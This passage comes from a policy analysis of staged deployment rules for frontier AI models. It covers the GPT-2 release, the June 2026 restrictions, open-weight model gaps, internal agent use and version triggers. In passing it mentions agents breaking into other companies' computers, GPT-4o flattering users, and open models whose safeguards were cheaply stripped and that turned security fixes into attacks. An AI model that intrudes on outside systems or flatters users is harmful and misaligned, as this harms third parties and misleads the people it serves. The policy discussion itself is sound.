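The rule is also weak against rarer faults. If the fault caused an incident only once in 20 million hours, the company would have about a 13% chance of noticing it in any of the three stages. The model would probably go to everyone and then cause about five incidents a month, so monitoring after release would have to catch the fault.

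### What actual releases have shown

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company feared that people would use the model for spam and fake news, so it published a small version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version with 1.5 billion in November.

OpenAI used the nine months of GPT-2's staged release to look for misuse and let outside researchers study the model. In a Cornell survey cited in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019), people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. The company based its decision to release the full model on evidence from the earlier stages, but it made that decision alone.

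OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by capping the number of users, and anyone could download each version. OpenAI could therefore withhold later versions but not recall those already released. Competitors didn't have to wait either. In August 2019 two recent graduates announced that they had built a copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing, which weakened the case for holding the original back.

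The events of June 2026 are better evidence about hosted models, although the government forced some of them. In their letter to the administration, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote that on 12 June the Department of Commerce told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. They added that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide within hours.

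A defined set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration.

These events show that a provider can stop a model within hours and reopen it to a chosen group, the two technical abilities a phased-release rule needs most. They also show that the provider must be able to check who qualifies for access. A list of approved organisations worked, while a rule about nationality led to a shutdown for everybody.

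They are much weaker evidence that staged release reveals faults. Mythos 5's partner stage lasted four days, and the department negotiated the end of the controls with Anthropic privately. Nobody outside knows what evidence, if any, the partners supplied. The senators objected to secret and unpredictable restrictions, though not to restrictions as such, because they feared these would drive customers to Chinese models. They asked for a statutory process with public criteria and a way to appeal.

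### Which practices could a law make binding?

A law could fairly easily require what Anthropic and OpenAI have already done with hosted models. It could make a developer initially limit access to a list of approved organisations for a minimum period, and stay able to switch the model off or return to the previous stage within hours. An inspector could check compliance from the list, the dates and an occasional drill. A requirement to publish a release plan would be just as easy to check.

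The decision to move from one stage to the next is harder to legislate for. OpenAI decided in 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but a statute can't define in advance how strong the evidence must be for every kind of model. It could require developers to name their measurements and thresholds before the first stage begins, and let the regulator reject them. This would prevent developers from choosing their test of success after seeing the results.

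Export controls, which the Department of Commerce used in June, govern which countries and people may have a technology. They are poorly suited to deciding whether a model has worked well enough for a million people to be offered to ten million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal body could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own emergency orders. Those orders would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the Secretary would have to justify them if the developer asked for a hearing. A medicine-style system would instead require the developer to justify each expansion, so Congress would need to create a separate power for it.

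A state might be the first to require staged release. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting in connection with catastrophic risk. Staged release is not on that list, but a state could hardly run such a scheme without demanding evidence from developers, and a court might well treat that demand as one of the barred duties.

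## Models and uses that a deployment limit would not reach

A federal or state staged-release rule would slow only the models and uses it covered. People could use a model with public weights instead, and the developer could run its own model at large scale inside the company before the first stage began. Frequent new versions, resale and users abroad would create other gaps. Careful drafting can close most of the gaps, but it can do little about foreign developers that publish their weights.

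### How far behind open models are

Nobody can stage the deployment of published weights or recall them, so the effect of a cap on hosted models depends on how soon an open model matches the one the law restricts.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared scores on a general index of capability. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the best hosted model from 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

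Those figures grow every day until a better open model appears. The gap on the day the weights came out is more useful for a staged release, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro it was only 64 days. In the worked example of a 95-day timetable, day 64 falls in the third stage, when all paying customers already have the agent. An open model with the same gap would arrive a month before general release.

The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives the research group Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But the size of the gap depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found Z.ai's previous model about six months behind overall but only four in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight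 to ten on private ones. Models may do better on tests their developers can see in advance, so 64 days could well be too short an estimate.

### What a lead of a few months is good for

A deployment limit meant to catch faults in one model still works after a competing open model appears. If a new agent tends to break into other people's computers, the open model doesn't expose anyone to that fault, though it may have faults of its own. The limit becomes less useful only if many people switch to the open model, whose use nobody is monitoring.

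A deployment limit meant to keep a dangerous ability scarce stops working when somebody publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already made restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos pointless. That claim is too strong if defenders can use the remaining months to repair their systems.

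The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, doubts that the lead is still safe. It cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Barry's estimate of the lead is only a month or two longer, so the disagreement is mainly about how much safety such a lead provides. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. This is the better test for hacking, because a model six months behind Mythos can still be dangerous.

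Open models also tend to have weaker safeguards than hosted ones. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.3 originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but removing most of its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and lowered the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%, according to the House report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

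Defenders seem to be using the time. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a rush to repair software after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. But a repair helps only when it reaches people's machines. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received them. A law that gives security teams a new model first should therefore allow time to deliver repairs as well as write them.

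### Would a cap push customers to open models?

American companies already use Chinese open models heavily. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Chinese models make up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face (Stan, *Hugging Face CEO*, 2026).

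These companies chose the models because they were cheap and easy to adapt, not because a law kept them from something better. Their choices show that switching is possible, but not that a cap would cause it. The closest test so far came in June 2026, when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make open models more attractive. But the restrictions ended within three weeks, too soon to show whether customers would leave permanently.

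A short cap probably wouldn't drive many people to open models, because they could keep using the previous hosted model. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Anthropic's current one. A customer waiting for Fable 5.2 could save money by switching to Kimi but would gain little capability. Interconnects AI notes that many people still pay for the most capable model even as open ones improve. After a year under a cap, however, the hosted model could be clearly worse than one anybody can download.

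A deployment cap might even slightly lengthen the American lead over Chinese developers. The House committees say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Collecting answers this way would be harder during a stage open only to vetted organisations.

For developers within its reach, a law could treat publishing the weights as the last stage of deployment, requiring a separate decision. Two Chinese companies have voluntarily tried something similar. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It used the time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only on hosted servers from 23 October and promised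 the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Two weeks is too short to find rare faults, but the delays show that a hosted stage before publication is practical.

American proposals on open-weight models conflict. In July, the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit them, against strong opposition from industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). The House chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). That would protect some important systems from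 a bad model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

Open weights defeat any long-term cap on a capability, but they only weaken a two- or three-month cap meant to find faults in a particular hosted model.

### Use inside the developer's own company

A cap on the number of customers would not limit a developer that ran thousands of agents for its own research. The best public indication of the scale of such use comes from a letter that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sent to the prime minister on 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The figure measures monetary value, not hours or risk, but it suggests that internal use is far more than a small trial.

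A developer running 10,000 agents around the clock would use up the 100,000 agent-hours of the worked example's first stage in ten hours, and the 10 million of its third stage in six weeks. If the law counted agent-hours only from the first sale, the cap would not cover any hours run before it, even though agents can harm outsiders during those hours, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

Product law usually starts to apply when a product is sold, which is reasonable because the maker is supposed to be looking for faults before then. Requiring permission for every experiment would slow that work, including safety tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour. But unlike a car on a test track, an AI agent with internet access can get into another company's computer systems while it is still being tested.

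A better trigger would be what the model can access, whoever is using it. The stages could start as soon as agents have access to the live internet, outside accounts or the developer's own critical systems. Sealed tests would stay exempt unless an agent got out. Internal use would also become a proper first stage, with logged hours that count as evidence, though incomplete evidence because AI researchers don't use a model the way the public does.

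A limit on internal use would be harder to enforce than to draft. If a company offers a model to too many customers, thousands of people can see it, but only employees can see excessive internal use. California's summaries of internal risks give the state information but don't limit internal use. Enforcing a cap would require inspectors with access to logs, and protection for employees who report a breach.

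A limit tied to market release does not cover any internal use, but one tied to access would cover most of it if the authority could check the records.

### When every version is a new model

Going by Raschka's figures, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around 9 June and Fable 5.1 around 1 September. Fable 5.2 was out by 11 November. The gaps were about 84 days and at most 71 days, both shorter than the 95-day timetable. If every version had to start again at the first stage, a newer one would be ready to start before the old one reached everyone, and repairs would have to wait too.

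If the law exempted minor versions instead, developers would have a reason to call every version minor. Version numbers are already a poor guide to how much a model's capability has changed. Fable 5.1 scores 166 on Epoch AI's general capability index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Fable 5.2 scores 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI describes an eight-point difference as similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

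A deployment limit triggered only by a new base model, the product of the first and largest part of training, would also miss some models with worrying abilities. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had the same base model as its predecessor and that every gain came from later training (quoted in noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Yet the company was worried enough about the model's hacking ability to delay releasing the weights.

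| What restarts the stages | What the rule would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any new version | Every change, including one like GPT-4o's flattery | Holds up repairs and small improvements |
| A new base model | Large and infrequent changes | Misses GLM-5.3 |
| A set rise in measured capability | A big jump under any name | Misses faults that leave capability unchanged |
| A new permission, such as logging in to accounts | New kinds of harm | Misses a much more capable model with the same permissions |

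The best rule would probably restart the stages after either a set rise in capability or a new permission. Each version's capability should be compared with that of the last version that completed all the stages, not the version just before it. If the threshold is six points and a developer releases a series of two-point updates, none would reach the threshold compared with its predecessor, but the third would compared with the last fully staged version. The EU's test of "substantial modification" is easier to avoid, because a provider can plan for a change in its first assessment.

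Hacking and biology would each need their own threshold, because an overall score can hide a jump in one dangerous skill. The regulator should also use private tests, because open models look much better on public ones. The thresholds have to be larger than the measurement error, or companies and officials will argue over every point.

A rule based on capability would miss updates like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users. For such updates, a short trial that tests for the relevant behaviour, with a quick way to restore the old version, is more proportionate than three months of staged deployment. With these additions, legislation can cover new versions of existing models fairly well.

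### Resale and accounts that run many agents

A cap on users misses people who reach a hosted model through another company's product, and it counts a customer running a thousand agents as one user. But every request passes through servers that the developer controls or can get figures from, so a cap on total requests or agent-hours would cover both cases without the need to identify the final users.

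Limits per account are weaker than a total cap. The House committees describe fraudulent accounts created to copy models, but someone could also create fake accounts to run more agents than the law allowed. Identity checks on large customers would make this harder, though probably not impossible. A total cap would still hold, because agents run from fake accounts would count toward it too.

Resale of an open model leaves no such record. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would help a hospital find out whether its software contains a model with a known fault, but it wouldn't limit how many hospitals use that model. Someone who downloads the weights for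 private use also has no buyer to give a list to.

Drafting can therefore close the resale route for hosted models, while for open ones a disclosure rule mainly speeds up correction.

### What one country can do alone

A government can control what companies offer to people in its territory and, if a developer is based there, what that developer does worldwide. The American restrictions of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, including customers outside the United States. The EU could make foreign providers stage their releases in Europe, but it could not easily make an American company delay a release in Brazil.

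Some Europeans would get around a local cap by connecting through a computer abroad. This is a minor problem, since most people won't bother and a provider can check payment details. A single US state would have more trouble enforcing a cap, because its residents often cross state lines and many companies have offices both inside and outside the state.

A country that limits deployment alone also benefits from people elsewhere using a new model first, because many of its faults come to light before the model is released there. But the country's residents wait longer for improvements, and a small market might not get some models at all. The benefit is also much smaller for agents than for chatbots, because an agent run in Texas can break into a server in Poland whatever the EU's rules are about using it in Poland.

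Covering those cases would require an agreement among the countries where the leading developers are based, above all the United States and China. The agreement would need to set a common trigger for the stages and a minimum hosted period before anyone publishes weights, and commit each country to stopping a release when another country finds a serious fault.

Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, none of which stages or caps deployment: human control over AI, openness about risks with quick reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

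The reporting guardrail could still make national caps work better. If authorities learned within days of a fault found in another country's first stage, they could stop their own releases before the next step. AISI has promised to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and a shared definition of an agent incident would be useful to include.

China belongs to the G20, but an agreement to hold back open weights would be difficult. The House chairmen regard China's open models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and they mainly propose that America publish competitive models of its own. That would give businesses a safer supplier, but it would also release more capable weights that cannot be recalled. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that Chinese companies see some of the same dangers, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting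 foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did so for commercial or strategic reasons, hosted models would keep their lead over open ones for longer, and a staged release would have more time to work.
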